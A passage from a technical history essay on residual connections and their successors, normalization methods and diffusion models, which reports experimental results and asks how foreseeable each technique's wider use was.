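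### The derivative of the shortcut

Training adjusts an early layer using the gradient there, which is how much the loss would change if that layer's output changed slightly. In a plain network, this gradient is a product with one factor per layer. If each factor were 0.8, the product over 50 layers would be about 0.00001, and the early layers would hardly learn.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what the shortcut does to this product. Call the input of block l x_l, so that x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l). Applying this repeatedly up to a later block L gives

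x_L = x_l + Σ F(x_i), summing over blocks l to L − 1.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss E is then

∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂x_l Σ F(x_i)).

The 1 is the derivative of the added x. It carries the gradient at block L back to block l unchanged, however little the layers in between contribute. The two terms could cancel only if the second were −1, which is unlikely to happen for every training example at once.

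This depends on the shortcuts passing x on unchanged. If each shortcut multiplied x by 0.9, the 1 would become 0.9^54 ≈ 0.003 after 54 blocks, and with a factor of 1.1 it would become about 172. Kaiming He and colleagues altered the shortcuts of a 110-layer network, which has 54 blocks, and measured its test error on CIFAR-10.

| Shortcut | Test error |
|---|---|
| x unchanged | 6.61% |
| x and F(x) both halved | 12.35% |
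| x halved, F(x) unchanged | above 20% |
| x passes through a learned matrix | 12.22% |
| Learned gates on x and F(x), best setting | 8.70% |

The learned matrix could have copied x exactly, so its poor result is again a failure of training rather than a limit on what the network could represent.

The calculation doesn't fully explain why plain networks degraded. In 2015 the same researchers had argued that vanishing gradients were probably not the cause, because their plain networks used batch normalization (covered in the next section) and had gradients of a healthy size. They left the cause for later study. The formula is also exact only if nothing changes the sum after the addition, but the 2015 design then set negative values to zero. Moving this operation inside F let the team train a 1,001-layer network to an error of 4.62%.

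### The ImageNet comparison

Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain and residual networks with the same depth, width and number of parameters on ImageNet. The table shows the share of validation images that each network's first guess got wrong.

| Depth | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the shortcuts made training faster but hardly changed the final error. Their larger benefit appears in the second row, where extra depth raised the plain network's error but lowered the residual network's. A reviewer who saw only the 18-layer results would have called the shortcuts a minor convenience.

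The 34-layer networks use twice as many operations per picture as the 18-layer ones, but the plain 34-layer network performed worse than the plain 18-layer one. Residual connections are therefore one of the cases, mentioned in the first section, whose benefit is hard to express as a compute-equivalent gain.

A 152-layer residual network needed fewer operations per picture than VGG-19, a 19-layer network from 2014 (11.3 billion against 19.6 billion). An ensemble of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 3.57% of the test pictures, compared with 6.66% for GoogLeNet, an entry from the year before. A 1,202-layer residual network trained without difficulty on CIFAR-10 but did worse on new pictures than a 110-layer one, which the researchers attributed to overfitting.

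The team also won contests in detection, which requires a box around each object, and segmentation, which requires its outline. Those entries included other improvements, so the team also ran a cleaner test, replacing VGG-16 with a 101-layer residual network and leaving the rest of the detection system unchanged. The score on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, rose from 21.2 to 27.2.

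### The forecast and the evidence for it

He and colleagues concluded from these results that the principle was "generic", and they expected it to be "applicable in other vision and non-vision problems". The wins they cited support the prediction about vision much better than the one about non-vision problems, because every experiment used images. The detection systems also started from networks already trained on ImageNet, so their success partly reflects what those networks had learned about images.

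The mechanism is better evidence because the argument about copying a shallow network applies to any stack of layers, and y = F(x) + x requires only that F(x) and x be lists of numbers of the same length. The paper presents the formula for ordinary layers first, then notes that it also works for convolutional ones.

Nobody had shown that other fields needed such deep networks. The 2014 translation network with attention had a single recurrent layer in each direction. If translation gained nothing from more layers, a method for training many of them would be of little use there.

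### Highway networks and the dispute over priority

Evidence from networks without convolutions already existed. In May 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had proposed layers of the form

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x)).

Here T(x) is a gate, a learned value between 0 and 1. The layer passes x on almost unchanged when the gate is near 0 and replaces x with H(x) when it is near 1. The idea came from the LSTM, which uses gates to carry information across many words. Training starts with the gates set so that each layer mostly copies its input.

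The researchers used fully connected layers, which have no structure specific to images, to classify handwritten digits. Plain networks became much harder to train as they grew from 10 layers to 100, while highway networks did not. A longer paper that July, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), reported that a 100-layer highway network reached a training loss more than 100 times lower than a plain network of similar size. The experiments used only small images, but the plain networks' difficulty was clearly not specific to convolutions.

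He and colleagues cited both papers and called the work "concurrent". They pointed out that their shortcuts have no parameters and never close, and that highway networks had not yet shown better accuracy at depths over 100 layers. Schmidhuber has since contested the credit. In *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025), he presents a timeline of the idea and notes that a paper on it has become the most cited scientific article of the century. His claim, as akmaier summarises it in *Five Months in Munich*, is that residual learning is 24 years older than the Microsoft paper and was already used in the LSTM.

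Both sides have a case. The formula in the highway paper first appears with two separate gates, one for H(x) and one for x, and fixing both at 1 gives exactly the residual connection. But the networks that Srivastava and colleagues built tied the gates so that they always added up to 1, which rules out that setting. In the 2016 table, tied gates had 8.70% error, against 6.61% without gates. The Microsoft group ran that comparison on its own network, although it did search for the gates' best starting value. It seems fair to credit the Swiss group with the first published demonstration that carrying the input forward makes 100-layer networks trainable, and the Microsoft group with the simpler form and with showing that it worked well on a hard task.

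### If Microsoft had withheld its paper

Other researchers were close to the idea in 2015. The NIPS record of *Training Very Deep Networks*, the longer highway paper, contains five reviews. One reviewer had thought of using the same LSTM trick but "didn't start the work just yet", and encouraged the group to try ImageNet. Another suggested initializing every layer to output an exact copy of its input, and asked how the gates improved on that.

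If He and colleagues had withheld their paper, the highway papers would still have been public, and removing the gates is easy to try. The ImageNet demonstration would have taken longer to replace, since it required far more computing power and careful engineering. A delay of months seems more likely than one of years, though this is a guess. Withholding the highway papers instead might have caused even less delay, because members of the Microsoft group had already reported the degradation problem in a separate 2015 paper. But the two discoveries were not fully independent, since He and colleagues knew of the highway papers by the time they published and those papers may have helped them.

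### Speech, translation, proteins and Go

Other fields took up residual connections within a year. In September 2016 DeepMind used them in WaveNet, which generated speech, and Google used them in a translation system with eight-layer recurrent networks. The same month, a group in Chicago used residual networks to predict which parts of a protein touch each other. The Transformer, introduced in June 2017, also used residual connections.

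In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In an ablation, residual connections raised its Elo rating by more than 600 points, a gap at which the stronger player wins about 97% of games. A Go board resembles a small picture, so this was a smaller step than the one to speech. In December 2018 the first version of AlphaFold, which had 220 residual blocks, won a protein-structure contest that its successor also won two years later.

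Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *mHC* that the layers inside F changed from convolutions to attention over a decade, while the addition in the residual connection kept its original form.

### Changing the connection itself

Standard residual connections add every layer's output to a running sum with the same weight, so in the usual Transformer design the sum grows with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks. Since 2024, several groups have tried to address this weakness by replacing the fixed weights with learned ones.

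In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance keep several copies of the running sum, usually four, and let the network learn how to mix them between layers. They tested this on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 1.3 billion out of 7 billion. Trained on 500 billion tokens, it converged 1.8 times faster than the same model with ordinary connections and scored 47.8 instead of 41.8 on a set of school science questions. The gain was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. Its average benchmark score rose from 70.1 to 71.0, and it trained without the sudden jumps in loss that the version with ordinary connections had.

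The stability did not hold at 27 billion parameters, where Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek saw the loss of a model with hyper-connections surge about 12,000 steps into training. Each layer mixes the copies using a learned matrix, and the product of these matrices across the whole network amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000. The calculation is the same as the one from 2016, with matrices in place of 0.9 and 1.1. Someone who knew it could have anticipated the danger, even though the tests at 7 billion parameters suggested that training would be stable.

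DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only mixing matrices whose entries are non-negative and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. With two copies, the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) turns the values 10 and 2 into 7.6 and 4.4, and the total stays at 12. Multiplying such matrices gives another of the same kind, so repeated mixing cannot make the values grow without limit. In practice the largest amplification was about 1.6, and training took 6.7% longer than with ordinary connections. The table shows scores for the 27-billion-parameter models.

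| Benchmark | Ordinary | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

The advantage in loss shrank slightly between 3 billion and 27 billion parameters, so these experiments provide no evidence that the advantage grows with scale.

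In 2026, the Kimi team in China introduced a successor, Attention Residuals, which applies the attention described in the previous section to layers instead of words. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that each layer's input is an attention-weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so another version saves memory by first adding up the outputs within each block of layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that uses this version with blocks of eight layers. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) estimates a compute-equivalent gain of 1.30 for another redesign, based on models with 70 million to 626 million parameters.

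Some of these changes could make models harder to inspect. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most methods for interpreting networks assume a single running sum and do not apply directly to models with several.

Zhu and colleagues predicted that hyper-connections would be "broadly applicable and beneficial across a wide range of AI problems". They had tested image generation and classification as well as language, so their prediction was based on a wider range of tasks than the 2015 forecast. Researchers have begun trying mHC in other settings, including a small language model without attention| and a scheme for compressing and transmitting meaning|, but it is too early to tell whether it will spread as the original residual connection did.

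### Foreseeability in 2015

Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that residual connections could also apply to "non-vision problems", but they named none, and all their supporting results came from images. There is a stronger case that readers could have inferred this generality. The formula does not depend on the type of data, highway networks had shown the same difficulty and a similar remedy in fully connected layers, and groups working on speech, translation and proteins acted on the idea within ten months.

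The size of the benefit of residual connections in language models became clear only once the Transformer made depth useful. By 2020, GPT-3 had 96 layers, each with two residual connections.

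## Batch normalization: the function spread further than the method

The residual networks of December 2015 also used batch normalization, which two Google researchers had published ten months earlier. It keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range during training. Today's large language models still do this, but they use a kind of calculation that the inventors had considered and rejected.

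### Four numbers in a batch

Training programs usually process examples in small groups, called batches, and adjust the parameters once per batch. Each adjustment is one training step. An activation is one of the numbers that a layer computes for an example. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, take the m values x_1, …, x_m of one activation across a batch and do the following:

1. Compute the mean, μ = (1/m) Σ x_i.
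2. Compute the variance, σ² = (1/m) Σ (x_i − μ)².
3. Normalize each value, x̂_i = (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Scale and shift the result, y_i = γx̂_i + β. Training learns γ and β along with the other parameters.

Suppose an activation has the values 3, 9, 11 and 17 for four pictures. The mean is 10 and the variance is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5. Ignoring ε, the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If γ is 2 and β is 1, the next layer receives −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. If γ is 5 and β is 10, it receives the original numbers, so normalization doesn't limit what the network can compute.

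The result for each picture now depends on the rest of its batch. If the fourth value were 37 instead of 17, the second picture's 9 would be normalized to −0.46 instead of −0.2. A finished network should give the same answer for a picture whatever else it is processing, so after training it switches to a fixed mean and variance, estimated from many training batches. With a fixed mean of 8 and standard deviation of 4, the whole procedure in this example simplifies to y = 0.5x − 3, and a 9 always gives 1.5.

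Normalization also cancels the effect of the overall size of a layer's weights, the parameters that multiply its inputs. If the weights grew tenfold, the four values would be 30, 90, 110 and 170, but the normalized values would stay the same. Ioffe and Szegedy showed that the gradient for those weights would be ten times smaller, which restrains further growth. They argued that this makes larger learning rates safe, and their argument doesn't depend on the data being images.

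### Where the factor of 14 comes from

The main experiment used a version of Inception, an image network with 13.6 million parameters. Ioffe and Szegedy counted how many training steps each variant needed to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the highest accuracy the network reached without batch normalization.

| Network | Initial learning rate | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
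| No batch normalization | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalization and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with a higher learning rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The abstract's claim of the same accuracy with 14 times fewer steps compares the first row with the third. Batch normalization alone reduced the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. The remaining factor of about 6 came with seven other changes. The researchers raised the learning rate fivefold, made it decay six times faster, removed dropout and an older kind of normalization, weakened a penalty on large parameters, shuffled the pictures more thoroughly and distorted them less. Better shuffling alone improved accuracy by about 1%.

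Batch normalization contributed to the factor of 6. When the researchers tried the fivefold learning rate on the original network, its parameters grew beyond what the computer could represent. But better shuffling might have helped the original network too, and none of the reported runs tested this. The method's own contribution is probably a factor between 2.3 and 14.

Counting steps also overstates the savings in compute, because normalization makes each step slower. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, later timed a small image network and found that batch normalization raised the time for one pass through the data from 21 to 38 seconds. With that much overhead, a 2.3-fold reduction in steps would reduce training time by a factor of only about 1.3. The overhead varies with the network and the software, so this example only illustrates how far a reported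 reduction in steps can be from the compute-equivalent gain.

### The forecast about recurrent networks

Ioffe and Szegedy planned to apply the method next to recurrent networks, where they thought the training problems it addressed might be "especially severe". This is a fairly strong case of stated generality, since they named another type of network and gave a reason for trying the method there.

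The first test, *Batch Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks* (Laurent, Pereyra and colleagues, October 2015), found that normalizing the signal passed from one time step to the next did not help. Normalizing only the inputs to each layer made training faster but increased overfitting. The table shows the paper's results for LSTMs that predict the next word. Perplexity measures how uncertain the predictions are, so lower is better.

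| LSTM | Training text, without → with | New text, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.5 → 62.5 | 119.2 → 120.9 |
| Medium | 49.1 → 41.0 | 89.0 → 90.6 |
| Large | 49.3 → 35.0 | 81.8 → 97.4 |

Five months later, Cooijmans, Ballas and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Batch Normalization*, made the method work between time steps too. They kept a separate mean and variance for each time step, because activations behave differently at the start of a sequence. They also started γ at 0.1 instead of 1. An LSTM passes many of its numbers through tanh, a function that is steep near zero and flat further out, where gradients nearly vanish. A small γ keeps the numbers near zero.

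With these changes, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 95.4% on a task in which the network reads a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, in scrambled order. Predictions of the next character in a text also improved, from 1.38 to 1.32 bits per character. The forecast was therefore right. But anyone relying on the first test would have concluded that batch normalization did not transfer, when much of the trouble probably came from one badly chosen starting value.

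### Normalizing a single example

Even the improved version was awkward for text. Sentences differ in length, so only a few in a batch may have a fortieth word, and the mean and variance at that position are computed from those few. A sentence longer than any in the training data has positions with no stored statistics. Small batches also cause problems for images. In a batch of two, the normalized values are always −1 and 1 unless the originals are equal, so the only information left is which one was larger.

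Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, removed the dependence on the batch by computing the mean and variance across all the activations of one layer for a single example. If a layer's four activations for one word are 3, 9, 11 and 17, they again normalize to −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, but no other example affects the result. The calculation is the same during training and afterwards.

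Ba and colleagues tested layer normalization mainly on recurrent networks. A network that matches pictures with captions reached its best result in 60% of the usual time. Another, which generates handwriting in sequences of about 700 pen positions, trained much faster even with batches of only eight. But they found that batch normalization still worked better in convolutional networks. They suggested this was because units near the edge of a picture are rarely active and so have very different statistics from the rest of their layer.

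The Transformer, introduced in 2017, used layer normalization. Plain batch normalization makes language Transformers considerably worse. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2020) examined why in *PowerNorm* and found that the batch statistics of text fluctuate widely throughout training.

Zhang and Sennrich simplified the calculation further. Their method, RMSNorm, skips the mean and divides each activation by the root mean square of its layer:

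y_i = g_i · x_i / √((1/n) Σ x_j²)

Here n is the number of activations and g_i is a learned scale. For activations of 3, 9, 11 and 17, the root mean square is √125 ≈ 11.2, and the results before multiplying by g_i are 0.27, 0.80, 0.98 and 1.52. In a translation Transformer, RMSNorm scored 26.8 BLEU against 26.6 for layer normalization and took 7% less time. The same Transformer failed to train without any normalization. In a network for matching pictures and captions, RMSNorm took 41% less time than layer normalization.

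The ranking was different for images. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sennrich measured error rates of 8.25% with batch normalization, 8.83% with RMSNorm, 8.96% with no normalization and 10.49% with layer normalization. Because layer normalization did worse than no normalization, a reviewer who had tested it only on small photographs would have rejected it.

### An explanation that failed

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed batch normalization's success to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer gets its inputs from earlier layers, whose parameters change during training, so it has to keep adapting to a new distribution of inputs. In a small digit-recognition network, they showed that batch normalization made this distribution steadier and improved training, but not that the steadier distribution caused the improvement.

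In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalization helps training by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after each batch normalization layer, changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the layers' inputs less steady than in a network without normalization. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the unnormalized network. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

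Because the distribution of inputs may be the wrong thing to measure, Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of shift closer to what training does. They measured how much a layer's gradient changed after updating all the earlier layers. By this measure, networks with batch normalization had a similar or larger shift than networks without it. In a 25-layer linear network, the unnormalized version had almost no shift, but the normalized one still trained far better.

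Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. For a single normalized layer they proved the bound

‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · [‖∇L‖² − (1/m)(Σ g_i)² − (1/m)(Σ g_i x̂_i)²]

The left side is the squared size of the gradient at the layer's activations with batch normalization, and ‖∇L‖² is the same quantity without it. The g_i are the entries of the gradient without normalization, one per example. Neither subtracted term can be negative, so if γ is no larger than σ, normalization cannot make this gradient larger and will usually make it smaller. In Santurkar and colleagues' experiments, networks that rescaled activations in other ways trained about as well, even when the distribution of inputs was less steady than it was without normalization. They concluded that the benefit of batch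 normalization "might be somewhat serendipitous".

Other researchers accepted the criticism more readily than the replacement. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) describes the experiments as strong evidence against the original account, but attributes the speed-up to letting training adjust the length and direction of a weight vector separately. Bjorck and colleagues, whom Zhang and Sennrich cite, pointed to activations that grow out of control in deep networks without normalization. The evidence for smoothness also comes from only one type of convolutional network and a simplified linear one. These accounts may describe different aspects of the same benefit, and the original explanation seems the weakest of them.

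A technique can therefore be general even if its inventors are wrong about why it works. The covariate shift explanation implied that recurrent networks would gain the most, but the first attempts there failed. A reviewer who distrusted the explanation might also have dismissed the method, which most deep learning models used by default within three years. The measured speed-up and the argument about the size of the weights were better guides, since both hold whichever explanation is correct.

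### Networks without normalization

If normalization matters because it keeps activations in range, other methods that do this should also work. In 2021, a DeepMind group replaced batch normalization with rescaled weights and a limit on the size of gradients, and their "normalizer-free" networks matched the best normalized ones on ImageNet.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, found a simpler substitute for Transformers. They plotted the inputs of trained layer normalization layers against their outputs and saw S-shaped curves in the deeper layers. About 99% of the points lay on the nearly straight middle part, while layer normalization squashed the few extreme values. They replaced the whole layer with Dynamic Tanh:

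DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

The formula needs no mean or variance, and α is learned during training. The formula was compared with RMSNorm in language models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. At every size, the average scores on 15 tests were equal to three decimal places, and the final losses differed by at most 0.01. In these language models, the formula did need an extra scaling parameter and a tuned starting value for α.

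*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) then tested which property of the function mattered by replacing layer normalization in a Vision Transformer with different functions and measuring accuracy on ImageNet.

| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (layer normalization) | 82.3% |
| x, with no limit | training failed |
| x, cut off at −1 and 1 | 82.2% |
| arcsinh(x), which grows about as slowly as a logarithm | 82.2% |
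| Derf, an S-shaped function with a learned shift | 82.8% |

The second and third rows differ only in the cut-off, which is direct evidence that restraining large values makes training possible. The fourth row shows that a strict limit isn't necessary if the function grows slowly enough. Derf also did better than layer normalization on image generation, speech and DNA, but only matched it on a small language model.

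The substitutes are less dependable than these results suggest. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained a language model with 64 million parameters and found that Dynamic Tanh lowered the loss by 27.3% with a million tokens of training text, but raised it by 18.8% with 118 million. Two of six runs with a small Llama-style model failed completely. All of Verma's runs were short, with fewer than two tokens per parameter, so they do not contradict the good results from longer training, but they do suggest that switching would be risky for a developer.

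A finished model seems to need normalization much less than a model in training. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), researchers gradually replaced all 25 normalization layers in a model about the size of GPT-2 with fixed scaling and shifting. After fine-tuning, the loss had risen by only 0.0087. Batch normalization has always used fixed statistics once training is over.

Most large language models still use normalization. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the families that use RMSNorm. Image models vary more. Standard Vision Transformers use layer normalization, while many image generators use group normalization, which averages over groups of channels. Researchers are still looking for replacements, and *LENS* (November 2026) proposes learned substitutes for both layer normalization and the softmax in attention.

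### What a reader could have known in 2015

Keeping activations in range proved to be the general function. Batch normalization's method of averaging over a batch spread widely among convolutional networks but never became standard in Transformers. RMSNorm only rescales activations, and Dynamic Tanh doesn't compute averages.

Ioffe and Szegedy stated that their method should extend to recurrent networks, and a careful reader could have inferred that its function would be used more widely. Researchers had known since the 1990s that networks train faster on normalized inputs, and the argument about the size of the weights applies to any layer that multiplies its inputs by weights.

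The form that would spread furthest was much harder to foresee. Ioffe and Szegedy mention earlier methods that took their statistics from a single example and reject them because they discard the absolute scale of the activations. Layer normalization and RMSNorm discard it too. A reviewer who flagged the function in 2015 would have been right, but would have missed the Transformer two years later if they had followed only papers that used batch normalization.

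## Diffusion: a general method that went largely unused for years

Unlike attention, residual connections and normalization, which are parts of a network, diffusion is a procedure for training a network to generate new data, such as pictures or speech. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) presented it as a general way to model data that "can capture data distributions of arbitrary form". Few researchers used it before 2020. It became famous through image generators, so people often assume that it began as an image technique and spread from there.

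### Adding noise and removing it

A generative model learns which data are probable so that it can produce new examples. Simple probability formulas are easy to calculate with but cannot describe anything as varied as photographs. More flexible formulas usually require a sum over every possible photograph, which no computer can carry out. Sohl-Dickstein found a solution in physics. A drop of ink spreading through water goes from a complicated arrangement to a simple one, and over a short enough moment the change is easy to describe either forward or backward in time.

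The procedure does the same to data by adding noise in many small steps. For each number x in a picture, one step is

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_(t−1) + √β_t · z

Here z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and β_t sets the amount of noise. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6 on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). If β_t is 0.02 and z is −0.5, the new value is 0.990 × 0.6 + 0.141 × (−0.5) = 0.523. Multiplying by 0.990 keeps the values from growing as the noise builds up.

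After enough steps, nothing recognisable remains. A network then learns to undo the steps one at a time. If a step is small, its reversal also follows a normal distribution, so the network only has to supply a mean and a variance. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and applies the learned reversals in turn.

The claim about "arbitrary form" rests on a mathematical result that a process of this kind exists for any smooth distribution. That result does not show that a network of practical size can learn the reversals. Very deep plain networks had a similar problem, because good settings existed but training failed to find them.

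### The tests of 2015

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tried the method on points arranged in a spiral, short binary sequences, handwritten digits, small photographs, images of tree bark and artificial images of overlapping circles. For the binary sequences they replaced Gaussian noise with random bit flips, so the method already covered discrete data. The table shows the probability each model assigned to new examples, on a logarithmic scale where higher is better.

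| Data | Diffusion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Binary sequences, 20 digits | −2.41 bits | −2.32 (best possible) |
| Overlapping circles | 1.49 bits per pixel | 1.24 (best earlier model) |
| Handwritten digits | 317 bits | 325 (adversarial network) |

They also used a network that they had not trained for the task to fill a 100 × 100 pixel hole in a photograph of bark, and it continued a crack that ran into the hole. The tests were varied, but the data were either artificial or simple, so the results are much stronger evidence that the method works on more than one kind of data than that it works on every kind.

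In *Unsupervised Learning by Inverting Diffusion Processes* (July 2015), the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszar called the paper one of his favourites at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. However, Sohl-Dickstein says in Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art*, "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting." Both accounts can be true, since a reader can admire an idea without expecting to use it.

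Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, gave researchers a reason not to use diffusion. They train one network to produce pictures and another to distinguish those pictures from real ones. They were hard to train and sometimes produced only part of the variety in the data, but their pictures looked better than those from diffusion models. They also needed only one pass through a network per picture, while the 2015 diffusion models for images needed 500 or 1,000.

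### A second route to the same idea

The next advance came from a student who had not heard of diffusion models. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song and Ermon (2019) trained a network to estimate the score, the direction of change that most quickly makes a picture more probable. To generate a picture, a program can start from a random one and repeatedly take a small step in that direction, adding a little noise each time.

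But a random picture looks nothing like the training data, so the network has not been trained to give directions from there. To cover such pictures, Song and Ermon added noise of many strengths to the training data. They trained one network to estimate the score at every strength, and generated pictures by starting with the strongest noise and working down. They left network designs for data other than images to future work.

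After the paper appeared, Sohl-Dickstein emailed Song to point out how closely the two methods were related. Since Song had reached his method independently, withholding the 2015 paper would probably have delayed diffusion by a few years at most.

### Predicting the noise

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, combined the two lines of work. Because the noise is normal, a program can jump from the original picture x_0 to any step t at once:

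x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is the total noise, again with mean 0 and variance 1, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t. The network, ε_θ, receives the noisy picture and the step number and has to guess the noise. The simplified loss is the average squared error of that guess:

L_simple = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

Jonathan Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and raised β evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. At step 250, the two factors in the first formula are 0.724 and 0.690, so a pixel of 0.6 with noise of −0.5 becomes 0.089. If the network predicts noise of −0.4, the squared error is 0.01 and the implied original pixel is 0.50. By step 1,000, the first factor has fallen to 0.006, so almost nothing of the picture is left.

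Given the original picture, the score of the noisy one is −ε/√(1 − ᾱ_t), where ε is the added noise. Apart from a known factor, guessing the noise is therefore the same task as estimating the score, which is what Song and Ermon's method does.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows how much depended on the details. It uses the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower scores are better. The full loss, derived from probability theory, gives each step its own weight, while the simplified loss drops the weights, so training concentrates on noisier, harder pictures.

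| What the network predicts | Full loss | Simplified loss |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of the reversed step | 13.22 | training unstable |
| The noise | 13.51 | 3.17 |

Changing the prediction alone brought no improvement and changing the loss alone made the results worse, so a researcher who tested the two ideas separately would have dropped both.

The network had improved as well. Sohl-Dickstein's image networks used fairly simple convolutional and fully connected layers. The 2020 network had residual connections, self-attention and group normalization, and it encoded the step number with the sines and cosines that Transformers use for word positions. Diffusion therefore benefited from the techniques of all three previous sections, most of which appeared after the 2015 paper. Jonathan Ho and colleagues did not test the new loss on a network of the 2015 type, so we can't tell from their results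 how much each change contributed.

Limits on computing power explain less of the delay than one might expect. Training the CIFAR-10 model took 10.6 hours on a machine comparable to eight V100 GPUs, which were released in 2017, so a well-equipped laboratory could have run the experiment about three years earlier. The obstacle in those years seems to have been that few people were working on the method.

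### Overtaking adversarial networks

The table compares the 2020 results with those of the best adversarial network that Jonathan Ho and colleagues list for each image dataset. None of these models used labels. The CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the others are 256 × 256.

| FID | CIFAR-10 | Bedrooms | Churches | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Ermon | 25.32 | – | – | – |
| Diffusion, 2020 | 3.17 | 4.90 | 7.89 | 19.75 |
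| Best adversarial network | 3.26 | 2.65 | 3.86 | 6.93 |

The 2020 diffusion models matched or surpassed all their competitors on one measure of quality, as Quanta Magazine writes, but only on CIFAR-10 and only among models that did not use labels. An adversarial network that used labels scored better, at 2.67. On larger pictures, adversarial networks were still clearly ahead. Diffusion was also slow, taking 300 seconds to produce 128 of the larger pictures.

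Both weaknesses shrank within a year. In May 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI reported an FID of 4.59 on 256 × 256 pixel ImageNet images, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, a leading adversarial network. Their model could match BigGAN-deep with as few as 25 steps per image. Researchers then used language models to steer the noise removal towards a written description, which led to DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion in 2022.

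### The broader-impact statement

The conference that published the 2020 paper required authors to discuss their work's effects on society. Jonathan Ho and colleagues wrote that they were making diffusion "a generally useful tool" among generative models, and that this might amplify whatever effects such models already had.

"Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" (2020) warned that image generators could be used to make fake pictures and videos of prominent people for political purposes. It also warned that generated pictures could become harder to detect as their flaws disappeared, and that models could absorb and reinforce the biases of pictures gathered from the internet. All of these harms have occurred to some degree. In March 2023, fake photographs of Donald Trump being arrested, made with the image generator Midjourney, spread widely online. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist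 at Caltech, told Quanta Magazine that a diffusion-based app had produced highly sexualised avatars of her but not of men.

The benefits suggested in "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" have a mixed record. Creative uses in art, photography and music arrived quickly. Data compression has mattered much less, and the paper's own compression scheme depended on a procedure that is impractical for large data. The paper also suggested possible improvements in representing unlabelled data, for tasks from image classification to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

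The statement does not mention sexual images of real people made without their consent, or the use of artists' work as training data, over which three artists sued the company behind Stable Diffusion in January 2023. It also does not mention proteins or text. Jonathan Ho and colleagues mostly named things that people already did, or worried about, with earlier generative models. They foresaw the effects of a better tool for existing purposes more accurately than they foresaw new purposes.

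### Sound, video, proteins and robots

In September 2020, three months after the paper, two groups separately published diffusion models that generate speech. Listeners rated speech from one of them, DiffWave, 4.44 out of 5, compared with 4.43 for a strong version of WaveNet, which produces sound one sample at a time. Video took longer because it involves far more data, but in February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora, a diffusion model that could generate clips up to a minute long.

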